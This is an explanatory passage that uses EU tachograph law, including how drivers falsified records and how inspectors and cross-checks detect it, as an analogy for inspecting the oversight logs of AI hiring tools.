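EU road transport law already combines automatic records with inspections. A tachograph is a sealed device in a lorry or bus that records driving time, speed and distance, so that inspectors can check whether drivers take the required breaks. Under Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, approved workshops must inspect each tachograph at least every two years. Falsifying the records is a criminal or administrative offence, depending on the country.

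Sealing the tachograph did not prevent fraud. The tachograph detects movement through a sensor on the gearbox, and some drivers used magnets to block the sensor's signal. The tachograph then recorded a rest while the lorry was on the motorway. The record could be intact but false, because drivers had manipulated the data before it reached the sealed device.

In 2009, the Commission published guidelines to help roadside officers and workshops find such manipulation. From October 2012, Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009 also required new tachographs to compare the sensor's signal with an independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. The equivalent in hiring is to compare the tool's log with the mail server's log.

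Newer tachographs can also send data by radio to roadside officers while the vehicle is moving. The data include signs of possible manipulation, such as a power interruption or conflicting motion signals. Under Article 9 of Regulation 165/2014, officers must delete the data within three hours unless the data suggest manipulation or misuse. The data may never lead to an automatic fine and only help officers decide which vehicles to stop. A regulator could use daily counts from a hiring tool in the same way, to decide where to inspect.

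The rules also differ in how many inspections they require. Directive 2006/22/EC requires Member States to check at least 3% of the days that drivers work. The rules for AI systems require checks only on an "adequate scale", with priority for higher risks. The Commission may set a frequency for products with persistent serious problems. Without a minimum, an employer might reasonably expect that nobody will ever ask for its logs.

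A tachograph can work properly and still hold a false record, and so can an oversight log. The tachograph records driving automatically, but when the vehicle is parked, the driver selects whether the time counts as work or rest. A driver who selects "rest" while unloading the lorry creates a false record that no seal or second motion sensor can expose. An inspector has to find it another way, such as by comparing the record with the warehouse's delivery times or talking to the driver.
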